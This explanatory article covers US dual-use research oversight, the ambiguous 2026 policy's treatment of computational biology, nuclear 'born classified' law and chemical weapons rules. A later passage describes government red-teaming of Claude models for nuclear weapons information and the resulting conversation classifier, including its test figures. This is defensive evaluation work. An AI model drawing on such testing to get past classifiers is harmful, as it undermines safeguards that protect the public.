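# Dual-use research review and computational work relevant to weapons

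## What dual-use research review is for

Dual-use research review assesses, before a project starts and while it runs, whether someone could use its results to cause serious harm. It developed in the United States around laboratory work with viruses, bacteria and toxins, and is usually done by a committee at the institution doing the research. The committee reads the plan, weighs the good the work may do against the harm a hostile reader could do with it, and decides on what terms the work should go ahead. Reviewers do not usually aim to stop research. The US National Institutes of Health explained in *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of answers for universities, that research in the most worrying class is often vital to public health. An institution that puts a project in that class has to reduce the chance of misuse,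 but it does not have to halt the work or keep it secret.

Much of biology is now done on computers. Software predicts what a change to a protein will do, analysts quantify how an attack might unfold, and researchers test how much an AI system would help an attacker. Most of this work requires no dangerous microbes. It is hard to say whether and how committees created to review work with microbes should review it, partly because of how those committees came about.

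### Dual use, DURC and information hazards

The phrase "dual use" comes from arms control, where it refers to civilian technology that also has military uses. The US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* applied it to biology. One of its examples is the germ theory of disease. The nineteenth-century discovery that microbes cause illness led to better sanitation, and in the twentieth century it also led governments to develop disease as a weapon.

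A term that broad gives a committee little help in sorting applications because, as NIH conceded, much life sciences research has some potential for misuse. *Dual-use research of concern* (DURC) is the narrower class of legitimate life sciences research whose knowledge, products or technologies someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The official US wording also requires that researchers be able to foresee the dangerous output from current scientific understanding, and that the threat be significant, with broad potential consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Germ theory would not meet the "directly" requirement, because decades of further work lay between the discovery and any weapon. Experiments that make an animal influenza virus spread more easily between mammals are the standard example of research that does.

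An *information hazard* is a risk of harm that comes from true information becoming known. The risk doesn't depend on who produced the information or why. In the best-known case in biology, Australian scientists working on pest control wanted a virus that would make wild mice infertile. One version killed mice, including vaccinated mice that had been fully resistant to the original virus. The virus posed no danger to people, but the fear was that a reader might apply the idea to one that did. After the paper appeared in 2001, some critics argued that the journal should have cut the methods section or rejected the paper.

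The National Research Council committee defended publication, arguing that the techniques were already in the literature, that other scientists could have predicted the effect, and that the paper alerted people who work on defences. The first argument is strong, because an information hazard depends on what a finding adds to what an attacker could already look up. The second is weaker, because the committee itself called the deaths of the vaccinated mice "somewhat surprising", which means the paper contained something a reader could not have looked up.

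### From the 2004 report to the bird flu papers

The National Academies committee worked in the aftermath of the 2001 anthrax letters and under some political pressure. When the journal *Science* published a laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, a member of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the decision, but it did not pass. The committee's report described two dangers. Someone might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, or someone might use the results of research to create a new one. Congress had already addressed theft by requiring laboratories to register their stocks of certain pathogens and toxins, known as "select agents". But no national or international body had the authority to decide, before an experiment took place, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

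To fill that gap the committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. They are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a microbe resistance to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more virulent;
- make it more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts it infects;
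- help it escape detection;
- enable its use as a weapon.

The committee wanted existing biosafety committees to do the reviewing, rather than a new bureaucracy. American institutions already had some 400 of these, which checked the safety of genetic engineering under NIH guidelines. Researchers would tick one more box on the form these committees used, and the committees would refer hard cases to a national panel. Starting this early made sense because by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have often presented the results at meetings and discussed them with colleagues. At the publication stage, the committee preferred to rely on voluntary restraint by scientists and editors. It feared that a vague official category of "sensitive" research would scare people away from work needed for defence against biological weapons.

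It also recommended a standing advisory board, and the US government soon announced one. In March 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2004) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, intelligence and scientific publishing. The board first met on 30 June 2005 (NSABB, 2005). It could advise any federal department that funded life sciences research, but it had no power to forbid anything.

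The board's hardest test came in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, found genetic changes that let H5N1 influenza, a bird virus, spread through the air between mammals. The board advised them to publish their conclusions but withhold the details needed to repeat the work. After the teams revised their manuscripts, the board reviewed them again and recommended publication. NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists the health secretary's statement of 20 April 2012 agreeing with that recommendation. Both papers appeared in full that year.

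People still disagree about which piece of advice was right. Some worried at the time that the papers would serve as a blueprint for a weapon. But the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall argued, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), that restriction also does harm. She thinks scientists know too little about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows partly because research on it has been so hard to do. The timing is less open to dispute. The board had to choose after the experiments were over and the manuscripts written, which is the late stage that the 2004 committee had hoped to avoid. The dispute was entirely about knowledge, so it would have been the same even if both teams had kept their viruses perfectly secure.

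### A definition about knowledge, a rule about microbes

On 29 March 2012, three weeks before the secretary's decision on the influenza papers, the government issued its first DURC policy. A second policy, in 2014, required research institutions to conduct reviews too. Both used the definition of DURC above, which classifies research by what it yields. "Life sciences" was also a broad term, and NIH included bioinformatics and modelling in it. By this definition alone, a computer study that showed how to make a pathogen spread more easily could be DURC.

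The rules were much narrower, covering 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiments, according to HHS's summary. Under the 2014 policy, a project was in scope only if it directly involved one of the 15 agents in a form that had not been weakened, and also produced, aimed to produce, or was reasonably likely to produce one of seven dangerous effects. A modeller working from published data handled nothing on the list, so the project failed the first test and reviewers never considered its effects.

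Officials knew about this gap, and in 2013 they asked the public whether to extend the policy to *in silico research*, which is done by computation alone. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that two comments supported the extension and two more asked for guidance on how to review such studies if it went ahead. Another proposed dropping the list of agents and judging all research by its effects. The government kept the list, saying that reviewing DURC would be new to many institutions, and promised to revisit the scope later.

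There was a good reason to limit the DURC policy to a list of 15 agents and toxins. A laboratory manager can check an inventory against the list in a few minutes, whereas applying the phrase "directly misapply" takes judgement, and the NSABB had just reversed its own judgement on the influenza papers. A list of materials is also a reasonable proxy for dangerous knowledge as long as people can get that knowledge only by handling the materials, but computation weakens that link. The choice of list was still odd, because the DURC policy was meant to deal with information and all 15 names came from the select agent regulations, which cover physical stocks and, as NIH pointed out, do not apply to research information.

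The 2004 scheme would have had a similar problem. Projects came before a biosafety committee because somebody had filled in a form for genetic engineering, and purely computational projects don't require one. The boundary of review has not moved very far since. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns for tighter control of risky experiments, reads the US policy of July 2026 as not covering most purely computational work (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *On reading United States Government policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research*).

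Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, told the National Academies workshop that computer-made designs are only hypotheses until someone turns them into physical things. She thought that the need to filter designs and test them in a laboratory probably limits the danger for now. According to the National Academies' summary, other participants worried about the tools themselves. Someone could repurpose a model that predicts what proteins do in order to engineer a harmful agent, so the model's intended purpose is a poor guide to its risk. The two positions are compatible, because Stuart's point holds for any single design, while a published model can produce unlimited designs for people its makers will never meet, and nobody can recall it.

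### Three kinds of computational work

Computational projects have very little in common, and a reviewer who treats them all alike will ask the wrong questions about most of them. It helps to separate design models, misuse models and uplift evaluations. An invented project of each kind will serve as a test case. None of the three teams handles a listed agent, so the 2014 rules would not have covered any of their projects.

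A *design model* is a computational model that predicts the properties of biological or chemical agents or proposes new ones. Releasing one gives others a capability that may go beyond what its paper describes. Computational researchers also customarily share their code. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* told the National Academies workshop that they do so for 98 percent of published computational studies.

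**Project A** is a design model that a university group trains on published measurements of one viral protein. A user enters a change to the protein, and the model predicts whether the protein will work better, worse or about as well as before. The group wants to help vaccine developers anticipate how the virus may evolve and plans to release the paper, the code and the trained model together. The same predictions could also interest someone who wants to make the protein work better.

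A *misuse model* is a numerical or written model of how an attack could succeed, or of how AI changes its likelihood. It may contain almost no biology, but readers can learn from it where attacks and defences fail. Such models can be hard to separate from ordinary public health work. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the same workshop about epidemic simulations that helped officials make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers have used such simulations to find the paths along which a disease spreads and to see what happens when countermeasures fail. Health ministries need this information, which an attacker might also want.

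**Project B** is a misuse model. A small team of policy analysts divides an attack into stages and estimates, for each one, the probability that an attacker who has come this far gets through. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The team works this out once for an attacker without an AI assistant and once for an attacker with one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of four stages has a 0.5 probability of success. The attack then succeeds about 6 times in 100. If the assistant raises two of the stages to 0.7, it succeeds about 12 times in 100, nearly twice as often. A government deciding how to regulate AI would want that ratio, and an attacker could do very little with it. But the table of stages behind it could show a reader where most attempts fail and which stages an assistant makes easier.

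*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. An *uplift evaluation* is an attempt to measure uplift with a set of questions, expert probing of the system, or a controlled trial. The object of study is the AI system together with its user. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so these trials use a *proxy task*, a harmless task chosen because it needs the same skills as a harmful one.

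**Project C** is such a trial. A research team recruits volunteers with no laboratory training and randomly assigns them to two groups. Both groups try to complete the same harmless laboratory tasks, and both may search the internet, since anyone can already do that. Only one group has an AI assistant. The team compares how many people in each group finish and uses the difference to estimate how much the assistant helps with these tasks. The more closely the tasks resemble dangerous ones, the more the sponsors can learn about a real attacker, but the volunteers may also learn more skills that the sponsors would not want to spread.

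## Does a computational project fall under US research policy?

In July 2026 the US government replaced its list-based rules with a policy that has no list of agents. Purely computational work still seems to fall outside the policy's strongest parts, the funding ban and the review by a federal body. But an investigator who applies for federal money has to sign a statement about the computational work, and the wording is unclear about how much work the investigator should do before signing. The answer changes if anyone plans to make something designed on a computer, and it can change if a collaborator works abroad.

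### Modelling before 2026

The 2014 DURC policy, which followed a public consultation in 2013, left out modelling. A separate line of policy, on *gain-of-function* research, was about experiments from the start. Such research gives an organism a new or enhanced property, usually by changing its genes. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014. The first Trump administration let funding resume under a 2017 framework, provided that a panel in the health department vetted the riskiest experiments. In 2024 the Biden administration issued another policy, which was supposed to clarify which experiments the panel should review.

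That 2024 policy put DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. Section 6.2.2 of its guidance also encouraged institutions to oversee in silico work that might help someone design a dangerous agent, but this oversight was voluntary. Eleven years earlier, computational work had been the subject of a question in a request for comments.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that the order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and in the meantime suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH then told its grantees that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspend support for the rest, and require grantees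 to review their ongoing research, according to a notice reproduced on a University of Maine compliance page. The notice defined dangerous gain-of-function research as "scientific research on an infectious agent or toxin" that makes the agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

### Working through the 2026 text

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. Under it, federal agencies may not fund *dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research* at all. They may fund *potential DGOF research*, which could lead to the same dangerous outcomes, only after an independent federal review. Separate provisions restrict research abroad. The document contains no flow chart, but an investigator can put its definitions in this order:

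1. Does the institution receive federal money for life sciences research?
2. Is the project life sciences research?
3. Does it involve a country, institution or person "of concern"?
4. Does the work use a biological agent, or does anyone plan to create or modify one?
5. Could the work lead to one of seven listed outcomes, and could serious harm to society follow?
6. How likely is the outcome?

Far more projects meet the policy's funding and subject criteria than a modeller might expect. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research, including projects funded by a company or a foundation. The definition of life sciences research explicitly includes bioinformatics, and the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page begins its guidance on the policy with that definition. An institution with no federal funding has no such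 duty, but the government strongly encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and says that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for future funding. Stopping all privately funded dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research would require new legislation, as the drafters acknowledge in a footnote.

The question about entities of concern applies most directly to computational work. Agencies may not fund life sciences research that takes place in a country of concern, or that an institution or individual of concern conducts outside the United States. This ban applies whether or not the research is dangerous, so it would cover a bioinformatics project on crop yields. Computational groups collaborate across borders without shipping anything, so a co-author's affiliation may be the only reason a project is ineligible. Applicants must name everyone who contributes substantively to the project,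 and the agency checks the names.

A milder rule covers other countries whose oversight falls short of US standards. Agencies must assess the risk before funding research there that could reasonably pose a threat. It is unclear whether this rule applies to a modeller's partner in such a country, because the passage on in silico research makes an exception for entities of concern but doesn't mention inadequate oversight.

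For everyone else, the answer depends mostly on the term "biological agent". Both DGOF definitions begin with "research with a biological agent". The term covers toxins, microorganisms, other infectious material and their components, natural or synthetic, if they can cause disease or other harm. That is much broader than a list of 15 names, but it includes only physical things, and a computer file that describes a virus cannot infect anyone. The change from "on" to "with" since 2025 also suggests that the definitions require a physical agent, since a person can do research *on* a virus without having any, and it is hard to see how they could do research *with* it. One word is weak evidence, though, and nobody has explained whether the drafters meant anything by the change.

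The U.S. Government policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify an agent that came out of in silico research, if doing so would meet either DGOF definition. A group that uses a model to design a vaccine ingredient, and makes nothing more dangerous in the process, does not trigger it. Each proposal is assessed on the work it includes. If a team builds a model with one grant and applies for another two years later to make the agents it designed, only the later application triggers a review. If a different laboratory makes them, the question arises in that laboratory's application, but it may never arise if the laboratory has no federal funding.

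The seven outcomes are these:

- making an agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (life built from mirror-image molecules);
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventives, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
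- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Most of these outcomes come from the National Academies' 2004 list. The policy adds population susceptibility and extinct agents, and it drops the old category of turning an agent into a weapon, keeping only the reference to dissemination. To fall into either DGOF category, research must involve a listed outcome and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of agricultural trade. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh these consequences against any contribution the work would make to medical countermeasures.

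Likelihood is the hardest part to apply. Under the policy's glossary, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition of potential DGOF instead uses the words "could potentially result in". The glossary's phrase appears elsewhere, for instance in the rules about which institutions need a review committee and when a researcher must stop work. Applying the glossary's test to the DGOF definition makes sense, because almost any experiment on a pathogen "could potentially" go wrong, but the policy doesn't say to do so. Research is forbidden, rather than just subject to review, when there is a "substantial risk" of an outcome or when the researchers seek it. The policy doesn't put a number on "non-trivial" or "substantial", so two competent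 virologists could agree that an outcome had a one in fifty chance and still disagree about whether to send the project for review.

The likelihood test also suits models poorly, because it concerns the chance that the research itself will produce a more dangerous agent. With a published model, the worry is that someone else will use it to produce one later, without the original team's involvement or knowledge.

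### What "not prohibited" leaves open

Purely computational research, which includes building models and software and using them to design novel agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This sentence of the policy causes the most difficulty because it can be read as exempting such research from the whole policy or only from the funding ban.

The narrow reading limits the policy's reach by treating the exemption as an exemption from the whole policy. The sentence begins with "However" and follows a description of when the policy applies, so it is natural to read it as describing when the policy does not apply. CITI Program, which trains university staff in research compliance, takes roughly this view. In its guide, the requirements apply to AI-enabled work when someone plans to create or modify an agent in a covered category, or when an entity of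 concern takes part. Wain-Hobson, as noted earlier, also reads the policy as leaving out most purely computational work. An investigator who follows this reading confirms that nobody on the project will make anything and that no entity of concern is involved, then signs the statement required with every application if the project needs federal money.

On the broad reading, "not prohibited" cannot simply mean "not covered", because potential DGOF research is not prohibited either, and the government reviews it closely. The next paragraph of the policy requires institutions to evaluate *all* their life sciences research against the definitions, and life sciences research includes bioinformatics. Investigators deciding whether a project qualifies must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks along with the biological ones, and the definition of societal consequences mentions an information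 hazard as one possibility. The law firm Butler Snow, in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, advises institutions to expect to evaluate everything, proposed and ongoing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, describes an oversight framework for "all other life sciences research" besides the banned kinds.

Under this reading, the investigator also has to consider what the model could reveal or enable, write down the conclusion, take doubtful cases to the institution's committee, and reassess the model when it changes.

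Investigators probably do have to evaluate computational work, as the broad reading holds, but they will probably find in most cases that it is not potential DGOF, as the narrow reading holds. Research counts as potential DGOF only if it is done with a biological agent, could lead to a listed outcome, and could cause serious consequences. An information hazard can meet only the last condition, so a model whose release would greatly help an attacker still fails the first two if nobody on the project handles an agent.

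The sentence about purely computational research serves a purpose even if the words "with a biological agent" already exclude computation. The ban on entities of concern applies to all life sciences research, with or without an agent, so the drafters had to make clear that the permission for computational work did not override it. This answers the reasonable objection that the sentence would be redundant if those words already excluded computation, a reading lawyers try to avoid. It also explains the sentence better than an unstated plan to review software does.

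An investigator can file a one-line answer under the narrow reading but must also record reasons for it under the broad one, and an auditor could ask to see them. The Congressional Research Service repeats the "not prohibited" wording without settling which reading is correct. OSTP must also convene a group of agencies on AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this a new oversight body, but the policy only directs the group to monitor advances and gives it no power to review projects.

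### From the investigator's signature to the federal body

Before submitting an application, the principal investigator decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attests to the answer in writing. The institution then attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful. Nearly all modellers will answer no, which makes it a negative attestation, and the paperwork should end there.

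If a project might fall under the policy, the investigator goes to the *institutional review entity* (IRE), a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. Together they prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The agency sends both to the *independent third-party review body* (ITPRB), which is to be the only one for the whole government. The ITPRB should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving them, and the agency then makes the decision. Agency heads can ask for a 30-day review if the research responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

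The mitigation plan sets out how to change the experiment so that DGOF research never happens, rather than how to do dangerous work safely. It also includes safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology, and notice to journals before submission. Several of these safeguards would suit a trained model at least as well as frozen samples.

The reviewers may be less suited to a computational project. The policy lists more than a dozen fields that ITPRB members can come from, including cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, but neither computational biology nor machine learning. The ITPRB can add fields, and an IRE can recruit anyone it likes beyond the required minimum. But a committee could still meet every requirement without including anyone who has trained a model.

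After a project is funded, the IRE checks at least once a year that the plan is still adequate. If an ordinary project starts to look like potential DGOF, the investigator should halt it, prepare the initial analysis with the IRE and inform the agency. If it may have become actual DGOF, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution's designated official, the IRE and the agency within 24 hours.

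Penalties include the loss of current funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences money. They can follow a deliberately false attestation or, under a harsher standard, a failure to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decisions to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which the government uses against contractors and grantees who obtain money by false statements. An institution may be held responsible for an employee's actions.

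Most computational groups would file negative attestations, so they could come into contact with the oversight system through audits. The ITPRB may randomly check up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could check far fewer.

CITI Program noticed that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need an IRE. One part requires an IRE only where an institution proposes or supports federally funded research with the potential for DGOF. Another part requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. A computational biology institute with federal grants but no laboratory would need an IRE under the second passage but not the first.

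### Whether the system is running yet

Most of this depends on bodies and documents that the government promised for the months after publication. Counting from 20 July 2026, the deadlines are:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the ITPRB |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions; officials draw up the lists of entities of concern |
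| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up IREs and train researchers; agencies write the rules into grants and contracts |

The policy's introduction also gives departments 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance, so some of it could arrive in January and still be on time. NIH is working to a 120-day deadline.

It is unclear whether the ITPRB exists. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential DGOF research as on hold, pending NIH's own requirements. The Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on 16 November, the day before the guidance was due, and described implementation as ongoing. The briefing mentioned neither a functioning review body nor any published guidance. No agency is known to have issued guidance on how to treat in silico work, so both readings of "not prohibited" remain possible.

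NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, if a team on a mixed project wants to make and test what its model has designed, and the experiment is potential DGOF, that experiment is on hold. The team cannot proceed by applying for review and waiting 90 days.

Two related reforms also focus on laboratory work. In August, NIH (2026) proposed replacing its genetic engineering rules with a broader biosafety policy, which would cover research with biohazards "in laboratory settings". On 5 November, the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Congressional Research Service notes that this policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

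### Who welcomed the policy and who did not

The government's main claim for the policy is that it replaces several complex and subjective standards with one clear one. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, makes this claim and adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy contains the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a newspaper article that Nextgov quotes, he listed the policy's principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical enterprise has to monitor risk, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting it.

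Parts of the policy address earlier criticism. In January 2026, the Government Accountability Office concluded in *High Risk Research* that the health department should tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such work. The ITPRB will have to publish its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* had listed independent federal review and a funding ban among the options for Congress. The administration has now adopted a version of each without legislation.

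The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, credited the policy as a step toward holding other countries to American standards. Within the United States, he would rather see money go into safe facilities and training than into prohibition.

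Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported further doubts. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding undermines the best defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. But Vangie Dennis, also a consultant, praised the emphasis on oversight and transparency.

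All of these critics are talking about experiments with pathogens, and their strongest point, that a vague ban will frighten people away from useful work, applies only partly to computation. The condition about biological agents protects a modeller from the ban itself, but a compliance official who must certify every application under penalty of law, with no guidance on in silico work, still has good reason to send each doubtful model to a committee. Nobody can yet know how often that will happen, since the system has barely started, but the claim to a "single, clear standard" is already hard to accept for computational research.

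### The three projects under the 2026 rules

Project A, the model of a viral protein, is life sciences research under any reading. Suppose the university group has a federal grant and no partner of concern. The team works from published measurements and doesn't plan to make anything, so the investigator can sign a negative attestation. A careful investigator would add a page on what the predictions might help someone do, in case the broad reading prevails. The DGOF rules don't stop the group from releasing the code and the trained model, although institutions have a general duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

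Suppose instead that the team decides to test its predictions in the lab. If it tests isolated protein fragments that cannot harm anything, it is probably not working with a biological agent, but it is if it puts the changes into live virus. Testing changes that the model predicts will weaken the virus is unlikely to lead to a listed outcome. Testing changes that the model predicts will strengthen it may be DGOF research, because the team would be seeking a listed outcome. The more accurate the model, the harder it is to call that outcome "highly unlikely", so an accurate model could turn a reviewable experiment into a forbidden one. If the team decides to add lab tests partway through the grant, it has to tell the agency that its aims have changed, and it should take the new plan to the IRE before anyone begins.

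Project B, the staged model of an attack, may not count as life sciences research. The analysts multiply probabilities, and most of their knowledge of biology could come from interviews with experts. The rules would not bind them at a think tank with no federal life sciences funding. At a university with such funding, somebody might reasonably decide that the project pertains to the use of organisms and evaluate it. It would still fall outside federal review, because the analysts work with no agent and make nothing more dangerous. The only serious danger is that the table of stages might be an information hazard, but that cannot bring the project under federal review without an agent and a listed outcome.

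Project C, the trial with volunteers, doesn't fall under the passage on in silico research because its participants work at a bench. The team needs to check its materials against the broad definition of a biological agent, which includes things that harm only animals or plants. If the tasks are as harmless as they should be, none of the listed outcomes is expected and the attestation is negative. An AI company that pays for the trial and receives no federal life sciences funding has no obligations to the government under this policy, though a university that hosts the trial may have to evaluate it.

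A biosafety committee could still review the bench work in Project C. NIH's present guidelines would require this if the volunteers did genetic engineering at an institution with NIH support, and the August draft would extend the requirement to other biohazards. The committee would ask about protective equipment, training and waste, but it would not have to ask what the volunteers had learned by the end or what an attacker could learn about the AI system from the published result.

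## Which laws and rules apply outside federal research funding?

The 2026 US research policy applies through federal funding, so it doesn't bind the think tank behind Project B or the company that pays for Project C, but other laws may. Some control materials, such as a stock of virus, some control information, and some depend on what a person intends to do with either. A reviewer can quickly rule out a law about materials if nobody on the project handles any, but a law about information can cover a calculation that someone does unpaid on a laptop at home.

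Binding US law on biology mostly covers materials, and it differs greatly from nuclear weapons law. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme.

### Nuclear secrets that nobody has to classify

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, information stays in the category until the government removes it after deciding that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

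Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified" because, unlike ordinary classified information, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that under the Act the government has to show only that the information fits the definition and that the person publishing it had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it. The definition doesn't mention funding or employers, so on its face it covers a weapon design that a physicist works out from textbooks or by simulation.

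The government tried this theory in court in 1979, against the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), the defendants argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. The government replied that, even so, Morland had brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

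Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He cited a French team that, in the late 1930s, overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, an error that no nuclear physicist spotted for about a year. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which public facts mattered. He considered a wrongful ban the less serious mistake because a court could later correct it, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

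Warren's point about compilation is sound, and it applies to any model that combines scattered findings. His comparison of mistakes is less convincing. If the feared harm is large enough, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything, however little publication adds to the risk. Warren found that the article could materially speed up some countries' development of a weapon, but he didn't say by how much.

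In a brief, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that other technologies would raise the same problem, and named recombinant DNA as a possible example. The federation wanted the parties to settle out of court. Warren offered them a panel of two weapons scientists and two media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge. This panel would have resembled a dual-use review committee. The offer failed, and Warren issued the injunction.

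The injunction didn't keep the information secret. The defendants went back to court to argue that the key concepts were already in the public domain, as the District Court's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article ran that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether the government can apply the Act to information that a private person generated alone. The Act is still in force, and a university committee cannot declassify anything. If the attack in Project B were nuclear, the table of stages might contain Restricted Data even if the analysts had compiled it from open sources. They would need to consult the Department of Energy before circulating a draft.

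### How the nuclear agency tests AI models

The Act makes it hard for an AI developer to test whether its own model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, because the test requires a person who knows the right answers, and those answers are secret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, an exercise known as red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

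After a year of testing, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025. NNSA couldn't share classified findings, so its staff wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level they could share with Anthropic. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so it wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

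Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which can't be true of ordinary traffic, and that few harmless prompts were available to test for false alarms. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent. False alarms did occur in real use, when news from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons. These conversations were recognised as harmless in a second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together.

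The arrangement is a useful precedent for reviewing uplift evaluations, because it let a company act on secret results without seeing them. It doesn't let outsiders judge the risk, since Anthropic's account gives scores for the classifier but not for the models that NNSA tested. OpenAI's relationship with the nuclear laboratories is different, because it mainly helps the laboratories and only incidentally provides a check on the models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use OpenAI's models in their own research, including work on securing nuclear weapons, and OpenAI staff with security clearances review the uses.

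### Chemical weapons and the question of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers almost every country. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, which is lawful for treating drinking water, is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas a town with it. The convention's lists of chemicals determine what governments must declare and open to inspection. A poison that isn't on the lists, including one unknown when they were written, is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to kill people.

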